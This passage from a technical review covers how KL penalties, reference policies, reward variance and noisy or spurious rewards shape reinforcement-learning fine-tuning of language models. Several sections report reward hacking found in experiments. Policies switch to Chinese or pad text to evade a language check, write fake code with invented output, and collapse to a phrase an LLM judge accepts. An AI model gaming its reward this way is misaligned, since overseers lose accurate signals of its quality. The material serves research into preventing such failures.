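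They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, all of them listed. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each trained model found. FlowRL is an earlier method that is also designed to match probabilities to rewards.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
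| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, and HypoSpace counts only valid solutions, so varied but invalid answers can't inflate them. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal puzzles, it recovered 17.6% with groups of four responses, hardly better than GRPO, and between 25.6% and 35.3% with groups of 32, depending on ε. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from the 15 reported combinations of settings.

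Both teams also tried designing drug molecules, for which chemists want many different candidates. Each team counted the molecules that scored above 0.85 within 10,000 evaluations on a task called SYNTH. In one team's test, MARA found 1,796 and REINVENT, the established method, found 1,614, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the other's, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. REINVENT's results differ so much between these two nominally similar set-ups that the second improvement is hard to interpret.

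Either remedy can also favor rare responses that are bad. In the business-plan example, a MARA threshold of 1 would count all three responses as good and give each a third of the probability. This would cut the exploit's probability from 98% to 33% at β = 0.25, but raise it from 1.7% to 33% at β = 1. Inverse probability scaling would give the exploit 62%, because its reward is 4 out of a total of 6.5. A response with low reference probability and high reward may be a neglected good answer or an error in the reward model. Neither algorithm distinguishes these cases, so both are safer when the reward comes from an answer key than from a learned model.

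With inverse probability scaling, the result also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Rewards of 1 and 2 for two answers lead to a split of 33% to 67%, but adding 10 to both rewards changes it to 48% to 52%. Under the usual KL objective, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the result.

### One attempt and many

In RLVR, researchers often measure lost diversity by comparing Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 30% and its Pass@10 is 97%. If the trained model always solves one problem and never solves the other, Pass@1 rises to 50%, which on average helps a user who wants one answer, but Pass@10 falls to 50%, which hurts a user who can check ten.

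*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in models trained on mathematics and database queries. When training used a reverse KL penalty or no KL penalty, Pass@k often fell below the starting model's. The trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. The researchers regard reverse KL as a primary cause, and found that it led to a single style of solution, while forward KL led to several.

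Their method, DPH-RL, first samples several answers to each training problem from the original model and separates the problems that model nearly always solves from the harder ones. On the harder problems, training uses the reward with no divergence penalty, so the policy is free to change. On the others, training ignores the reward and only penalizes divergence from the original model, calculated on stored correct answers. With forward KL, this amounts to imitating those answers, which Li, Zhou and colleagues compare to rehearsal. Another version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the current and original policies with their average.

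In tests on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, DPH-RL reportedly beat GRPO on both Pass@1 and Pass@k and kept more of the models' skills on other kinds of problems. Storing the reference model's answers in advance also removes the need to run that model during training.

These results are consistent with the finding that forward KL alone can't restore diversity. DPH-RL also changes which problems carry a penalty and which carry a reward, so we can't attribute its advantage over GRPO to the direction of the divergence alone. The method preserves variety that the starting model already had. On mastered problems, it imitates the original model's correct answers in their original proportions, so a solution that was nine times as common as another stays nine times as common. It also needs an answer key to sort the problems, and RLHF doesn't have one for fiction, advice or matters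 of taste.

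## Why the same reward gives different results on different starting models

The target policy depends on the reward of every response, including those the starting model almost never writes. But training scores only the responses that the policy samples, so a high reward for any other response doesn't directly affect the weights.

Suppose a run samples 16,000 responses, for instance 16 for each of 1,000 prompts. If the starting model shows some behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that behaviour appears 1.6 times on average, and there is a 20% chance that it never appears. At 1 in 10 million, the chance that it appears at all is about 0.16%. The same reward can therefore give very different results on two starting models, because one sometimes produces the rewarded behaviour and the other never does, whether that behaviour is a good answer or an exploit.

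These figures assume that the probability stays at its starting value. Once a behaviour appears and earns more than the average reward, training makes it more frequent in later batches. Chance events early in a run can therefore have lasting effects.

GRPO also needs rewards to differ within each group, because it scores each response relative to its group. If every response gets the same reward, there is no update. Suppose the groups have four responses and only correct answers earn a reward. A model that is right 20% of the time gets a usable comparison from 59% of its groups. This falls to 13% for a model that is right 3.5% of the time, and to 0.4% for one that is right 0.1% of the time. GRPO's rescaling partly compensates by giving rare successes larger advantages, but only when a success occurs. A single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success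 when half the responses succeed.

### Reward variance

Learned reward models give graded scores, so ties are rare, but a milder form of the same problem remains. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse it using reward variance. For a single prompt, this is

Var(r) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − r̄]²,

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, and it gives little weight to responses that the policy rarely produces.

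When reward variance is low, the objective is nearly flat, meaning that small changes to the policy hardly affect the average reward. In the simplified policy that Sinha and colleagues analysed, with one adjustable number for each response, the slope of the average reward with respect to that number is the response's probability times its advantage:

π(y) · [r(y) − r̄].

A response has a small slope if its score is near the average or if the model is very unlikely to produce it. The squares of all the slopes add up to no more than the reward variance, so the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward.

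Razin and colleagues prove a related result for neural networks. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the starting model's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly. The result assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

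Suppose a reward function gives 1 to one good answer and 0 to every other answer. One starting model gives the good answer 10% of the time and another gives it 0.001% of the time, so their reward variances are 0.09 and 0.00001. If we treat all other answers as a single outcome and follow the exact gradient without a penalty, the second model takes about 7,500 times as long as the first to reach the point where it gives the good answer half the time. If we train on sampled answers instead, the second model has a 15% chance of producing the good answer at all in its first 16,000 attempts.

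### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the responses the starting model is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can take arbitrarily long, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. Their inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. If there are N possible responses and it ranks every pair among the rest wrongly, it is correct on only 2/N of all pairs, but those pairs are enough to make the good response more likely.

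Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 increases their variance, so comparing variances is meaningful only for reward models on a common scale. Even then, a reward model may use most of its range to separate sensible text from nonsense. If the starting model never writes nonsense, its outputs will get similar scores.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward functions. They treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label all the comparisons. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of the starting model's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth reward function by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores while keeping the responses in the same order. They then put all the rewards on the same scale.

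| Reward used in training | Reward variance for the starting model | Accuracy on the starting model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
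| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model did better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could decline. Policies trained with more accurate reward models reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting model, so accuracy still helps against overoptimisation.

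After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, and the negative values are partly due to including a reward designed to be accurate but slow, so they do not imply that accuracy is harmful. The table suggests that a benchmark of other models' responses can be misleading, because the reward model trained without comparisons from the starting model had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five and the lowest accuracy on the text it would score in training.

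### Matching the reward model to the policy

The same reward model can produce rewards with high variance for one starting model and low variance for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models that each give a high score to a different good response. One group of starting models often gives the first response and almost never the second, and another group does the reverse. Each group learns quickly from one reward model and may learn arbitrarily slowly from the other, even though all the starting models have the same average true reward.

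They then trained Pythia and Llama-3.2 models of up to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of up to 8 billion. The reward model that produced the highest true reward depended on the starting model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models and reports PPO runs on a supervised model from the Tulu family. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, so the scores could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank good ones. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy, such as when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train the Tulu policy. This mismatch had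 the strongest effect, and with it some of the reward models with top benchmark scores failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than those in the PPO run.

Low reward variance is one possible explanation for these drops. Another is that a reward model makes more errors on text in an unfamiliar style. In either case, a developer who picks the top reward model from a public ranking may get worse results than one who trains a reward model on the policy's own responses.

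### Random errors and errors that a policy can exploit

Researchers can't easily tell which errors in a learned reward a policy has found. RLVR allows a cleaner experiment because they can start with a correct checker and add errors of their choice. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a checker for sums of several decimal numbers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, both of which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. Each run lasted up to 500 steps with 256 responses per step, for a maximum of 128,000 responses.

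Some of the errors were random, meaning the checker gave the wrong verdict with a fixed probability regardless of the response. Random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the policy still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate rates of random error slowed training but left final accuracy similar.

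The starting model also affects how well training tolerates random errors in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes runs in which the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The simple calculation predicts slower learning in both cases, since right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones.

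A checker's systematic errors depend on the response, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. With this same reward, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

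Mistakenly rewarding wrong answers did more damage. Egashira and colleagues gave full reward to any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and added it at the start. When it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and then invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The 85.6% comes from a separate run; the "python" policy started at about 20%.

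Accuracy stalls when nearly every response triggers the error and earns full reward, because the reward variance is then close to zero and there is almost no signal left to train on. In another test, where the checker accepted answers that were roughly right, this happened by about step 50.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases to explain why some triggers stalled training and others destroyed accuracy. For each phrase, they measured how often the starting model used it. They also measured its conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing it scored under a correct checker.

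| Phrase in the starting model's responses | Responses with it are better than average | Responses with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Accuracy usually stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Less frequent | The phrase can spread with correct answers, and accuracy stalls | The phrase becomes rarer, with little effect |

Gupta and Joshi summarize this in a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The rule fits the slope formula above, but a single product can obscure the importance of the advantage's sign, which determines whether the result is a stall or a collapse. Gupta and Joshi also selected only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens with exploits that start at 1 in 10,000.

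The checker's overall error rate at the start of training predicted little about the final policy. Training stalled when the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When the researchers changed it to accept errors in only one of those directions, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the final policies were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward taught the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

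Using a correct checker on some steps helped, but the share of steps required depended on the error. For errors that caused a stall, using it on one step in ten prevented most of the damage. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, though more slowly, and recovered only when every second step used the correct checker. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

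*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that Egashira and colleagues inserted errors deliberately, and instead examines errors in a set of programming tests already in use. Real errors may be harder to find or may interact with one another. The survey includes several examples of policies that found real errors. In one, a language model acted as judge, and 94% of the trained policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another, 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seeds collapsed, mostly to empty answers. We would expect some runs to collapse and others not to if a run has to sample an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

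### Rewards with no information

Writing code without running it ruined accuracy on the decimal sums, but the same habit helped a different model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python-style reasoning on about 65% of the MATH-500 problems, although it could not run code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Encouraging code through prompts or reinforcement learning raised accuracy significantly. Whether a reward for code helps or harms therefore depends on how well the starting model reasons in code on the task.

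"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" reports the results of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using the correct reward and then progressively worse ones. The correct reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding the original model's most common answer raised it by 27.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong one by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested format by 13.8. Giving each response a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss raised accuracy by 21.4 points.

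The same rewards did little for other model families. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards, and the OLMo2 models made significant gains only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that use very little supervision. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others, so they advise researchers to test any new reward on several families.

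During training with each of the bad rewards, Qwen's use of code rose to about 90% or more. This change alone can't account for the whole 21.4-point gain. If answers with code and answers without it each stayed as accurate as before, moving from 65% to 90% code would raise overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, about 8 points. Even 100% code would give only 60.9%. The rest of the gain must come from better answers within each group or from problems on which switching to code helped more than average.

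Part of the gain may also depend on how researchers measure the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes raise its initial score considerably. A better prompt may therefore have produced some of the same gain without training.

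### Clipping, memorised answers or a stronger model

A random reward is unrelated to the response, so on average it should not make any behaviour more or less likely. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from training on random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits each update. The first version had left the mechanism open.

Clipping stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the new probability exceeds a set multiple of the old one, often 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Random upward updates can therefore affect common tokens more than rare ones and strengthen the model's existing habits, including a useful one in Qwen2.5-Math.

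In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains from random rewards require clipping by training the same model with and without it. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. These results are strong evidence that the gains do not require clipping, although it could still contribute in some runs.

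Their mathematical argument is weaker. They estimate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But the correction could still matter more over many steps, because random pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel while a small bias in one direction accumulates.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards misdirect them less. They calculate that when n of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards lose an average of n(G − n)/G units of the advantage that correct answers should receive. For 16 responses, the loss is 4 units when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. The total advantage of the correct answers under a correct reward is also n(G − n)/G, so under random rewards their total advantage always averages zero. The calculation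 helps to explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why their accuracy would rise.

Their experiments show that gains are not unique to Qwen. One Llama model had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. When trained with random rewards and no clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its updates became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy drifted with little improvement, while two stronger models gained at first.

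Another explanation is contamination, where the pretraining data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined this possibility for Qwen, and Yan, Li and colleagues looked for its effects inside the model in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). They gave models the beginning of a test question and checked whether the models could complete the question and answer it from memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of memorisation on MATH-500, while Llama and OLMo did not.

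During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan and colleagues also identified neurons in Qwen's middle layers that they could scale up or down to increase or reduce the apparent benefit of contamination. They conclude that the incorrect rewards activated a shortcut to stored answers.

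This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but the way they chose examples doesn't rule out other causes. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a change in format or style could produce the same pattern. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which they used as a test free of leaked questions. They attribute that rise to format and to abilities the model already had.

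Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems are consistent with contamination playing some role. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the models' pretraining data, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

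### Two models with identical samples and rewards

Comparisons between model families leave many differences uncontrolled, including the responses that each model samples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference. It used two checkpoints (saved versions) of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage with more high-quality and task-focused text.

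Each checkpoint generated responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to those responses. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, with the same rewards and the same initial values for the added weights. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and responses.

| Source of the responses | Model in training | Initial accuracy | Average gain (percentage points) | Best final accuracy |
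|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses. Both checkpoints received the same accidental rewards for wrong answers, so sample quality can't explain this difference. Sample quality may still explain why the later checkpoint's responses produced larger average gains for both models. Because the problems were synthetic, memorised test answers are also unlikely to be the whole explanation.

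The experiment is less informative about clipping. Two checkpoints give different probabilities to the same tokens, so clipping could affect them differently even with identical samples. One of the best runs reached 80% using responses from the weaker checkpoint, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs gained little or lost accuracy.

Mao and colleagues found that the task instruction also mattered. They replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a somewhat later checkpoint on random rewards. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a final line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every recorded test. The random questions could not have taught the model arithmetic, but some runs may have strengthened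 a general habit of working through a problem and finishing with an answer. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may only be a more reliable way of generating answers the model could already find.

A model's current accuracy is a poor guide to its reachability, which is its capacity to improve under given training conditions. Two OLMo checkpoints with the same 3.5% accuracy on the arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. In a standard run, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A checkpoint from much earlier in pretraining gained about half a point with either kind of reward.

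The checkpoint from early mid-training gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards over these eight runs, but four of them produced most of that gain. The effect did not last as mid-training continued. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Random rewards can reveal a model's unused ability, but they are an unreliable training method.

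No single explanation accounts for all of these gains. Memorised answers probably raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500, but they do not explain improvement on newly generated problems. The runs without clipping show that clipping is not necessary for the gains, and the runs with identical samples show that current accuracy and sample quality are not enough to explain them. In each case, the outcome depended on what the starting model had learned before reinforcement learning.

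### What pretraining leaves to amplify

Controlling the pretraining data is the most direct way to study that dependence. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on general mathematical text mixed with question-and-answer datasets in different proportions. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the pretraining mixture and suppressed the others. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' account of how common behaviours become more common.

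Training on the simpler problems in GSM8K also improved the models' results on the harder MATH set and, to a lesser extent, on AIME. Amplifying one pattern can therefore help on problems outside the training set, if the pattern is a good one. The reward function can reinforce a better pattern only if the policy produces it often enough to be compared with the others.

The models in *Echo Chamber* are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold in the same form for larger ones. Mao and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints provide some support at 7 billion parameters, since a small amount of mid-training changed how the model responded to random rewards. But the checkpoints differ in more than one kind of data, so the experiment does not show which part of the mid-training text caused the change. Outside researchers can't investigate this for most open models, because the developers publish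 the weights but not the pretraining data.

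## Choosing, moving or dropping the reference policy

Developers usually take the reference policy from the previous stage of training, but they can also pick a different model, change the strength of the penalty, replace the reference during training, use several references at once, or use none. The evidence on these choices comes from different algorithms and kinds of reward, and some of it conflicts.

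### DPO and the strength of the penalty

Some of the clearest evidence on penalty strength comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses. It starts from the target formula solved for the reward, r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives a loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

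−ln σ(β · ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

DPO has the same target policy as RLHF when it has unlimited comparisons that cover every response. With a finite dataset, its loss depends only on the responses in the data. If each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other, whatever the value of β. The policy can therefore overfit and move further from the reference policy than the penalty is supposed to allow.

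In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 comparisons, using each model's starting version as its reference. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with its own. The table gives the models' win rates, adjusted for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
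| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate text |

Two earlier projects had trained the same models with β at 0.1, which was too high for both. But halving Tulu's best β left the model worse than before training, and halving it again ruined its output. Small differences in the table may be noise, as the dip for Mistral at 0.05 suggests, but Tulu's collapse is too large to be noise.

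The log-odds identity helps explain the collapse. If labellers prefer one response 73% of the time, the target's log-odds must exceed the reference's by 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.005. The trained models spread such changes very unevenly over their vocabulary, and a penalty on the whole response does little to prevent an extreme change in one token. As β fell, a small set of tokens became far less likely, some by a factor of about 22,000 on average. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, so answers grew longer. At β = 0.01, Mistral's answers averaged 359 tokens, up from 205 before training.

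A strong penalty can limit how well a model learns to rank answers. Before DPO, Mistral gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of validation pairs. DPO raised this to 49.5% at β = 0.1 and to 70.4% with a weaker penalty, β = 0.005. The β = 0.005 model ranked answers best but scored lower than any other trained version, so ranking ability is a poor guide to how well a model writes answers.

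Liu and colleagues also removed the reference from the loss, which is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The best such model won 12.84% of comparisons, against 16.25% for DPO, and its answers averaged 744 tokens. With a reference that measured only how natural the answer was, regardless of the prompt, the best win rate was 13.63%. In these tests, a moderately weak penalty let the model improve while still protecting against runaway length, but the safe range was narrow and differed between two models of the same size.

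### How the penalty enters the update

The same β can have different effects depending on the code. Most training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares ways of using these estimates. Its experiments use RLVR, but the mathematics is the same for RLHF.

The simplest estimate for a token is ln(π/π_ref). If the program subtracts β times this number from the reward, the average update is the correct one for the objective. Some programs instead add the estimate to the training loss and differentiate it. The reference is fixed, so only the gradient of ln π remains, and its average over the policy's own samples is

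Σ π(y) · ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

On average, a penalty of this kind has no effect, however large β is, but it still adds noise. In tests with β from 0.05 to 1, training became unstable at 0.1 and 1 for a Qwen model, and at every value except 0.1 for a Llama model. The instability had no clear relation to β, as we would expect if noise caused it.

GRPO usually adds a different estimate to the loss, q − 1 − ln q, where q = π_ref/π. Its average gradient for a token is −Σ π_ref · ∇ ln π, which is the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead of the reverse divergence in the objective. Shah and colleagues found that training was stable with this estimate in the loss but collapsed when they put it in the reward. Overall, the versions with correct average gradients produced better models, both on the training task and on others.

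Readers therefore can't compare a β from a PPO run with one from a GRPO run, even if the rewards have the same scale. A correct estimate removes one source of instability, but it doesn't improve a poorly chosen β or reference.

### Borrowing a stronger model as the reference

The reference can be a different model from the one that training starts from. Liu and colleagues repeated their DPO experiment with two stronger references, an instruction-tuned Mistral model that won 20.55% of comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that won 34.40%. The table gives the best result across values of β.

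| Reference policy | Training Mistral-7B | Training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 16.25% | 10.46% |
| Stronger Mistral | 20.25% | 7.85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.37% | 11.17% |

Each starting model did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 is a fine-tuned Llama 2). With the stronger Mistral model as its reference, Tulu never scored above its original 8.50%, and it produced degenerate text at β = 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must be similar enough to the model in training. Four combinations are weak evidence for that rule, and Tulu gained only 0.7 points from the Llama 3 reference.

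Changing the reference also changes the effect of a strong penalty. If the reference is the starting model, a very large β keeps the policy close to where it started, but if the reference is another model, a large β makes the policy adopt that model's odds between the responses in the data. Mistral-7B did best at β = 1, and it reached 18.74% at β = 10, where fitting the preferences requires only a slight change from the reference's odds. Much of its gain may therefore have come from imitating the stronger reference model, whose score it never exceeded.

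A stronger reference policy, if it suits the model being trained, reduces the risk that a weak starting model limits training. Developers can detect a mismatch only by trying the two together, because nobody has a reliable measure of compatibility.

### Resetting the reference during training

Developers can also replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. In the ideal case, k rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/k, because each round starts from the previous target and multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds,

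π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k · r/β) = π_ref · exp(r/(β/k)),

where ∝ means "proportional to".

The penalty in each round measures only that round's change, so it can stay small while the total change grows. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, each round at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by about 1.4. Those odds are about 5 to 1 after 5 rounds and nearly 800 to 1 after 20.

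If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the exponents from k rounds add up to the sum of the rounds' rewards divided by β. This gives the same target as using the average of those rewards with β/k in place of β, so errors that differ from round to round partly cancel, much as they do in an ensemble.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, tested resets on Reddit summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

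| Starting model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

No fixed β matched the resets for the smaller Pythia model. Keeping the original reference but lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i gives the same ideal target as resetting in every round. This schedule beat a constant β but fell short of the resets. Since the ideal target is the same, the advantage of resetting must come from the path that training takes.

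They explain this by how sharply the reward changes around the policy. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current output. At a sharp peak, very similar responses get very different scores. If true quality changes gradually, some of those scores must be wrong, so a policy that settles in a flatter region should encounter fewer such errors. A penalty measured from the latest reference then helps keep the policy in that region, while a penalty measured from the original model does not.

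The measurements fit this account, but the supporting proof covers continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, not text. The proof also does not rule out a broad, flat region where the reward model's scores are all too high. Resets made little difference in DPO, perhaps because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

The advantage also disappeared on a second task, AlpacaFarm, which is a set of general instructions. With resets, three sizes of Qwen model won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons; with a fixed reference, they won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early, which may have left less time for the effect to appear.

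Penalising the gradient directly gave better results. This method replaces the KL penalty with a term proportional to the squared length of the gradient of the average reward, so it needs no reference policy. Its win rates on the same three models were 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. In one test, it made each weight update about two and a half times slower, but the total time barely changed because generating the responses took much longer than updating the weights.

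Resetting the reference policy ties the trained policy less closely to a weak starting model, and on one task it also reduced overoptimisation. But it does not limit total drift. If the reward is wrong in the same direction every time, each round moves the policy further that way, and the next round uses the shifted policy as its reference.

### Anchoring to the best checkpoint

A less aggressive plan is to find the best model so far and keep the policy near it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARMOR*, using RLVR on mathematics problems. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty until its accuracy on AIME 2024 began to fall while its training reward was still rising. The answer key was correct, so the decline came from a failure to generalise beyond the training problems, not from errors in a reward model.

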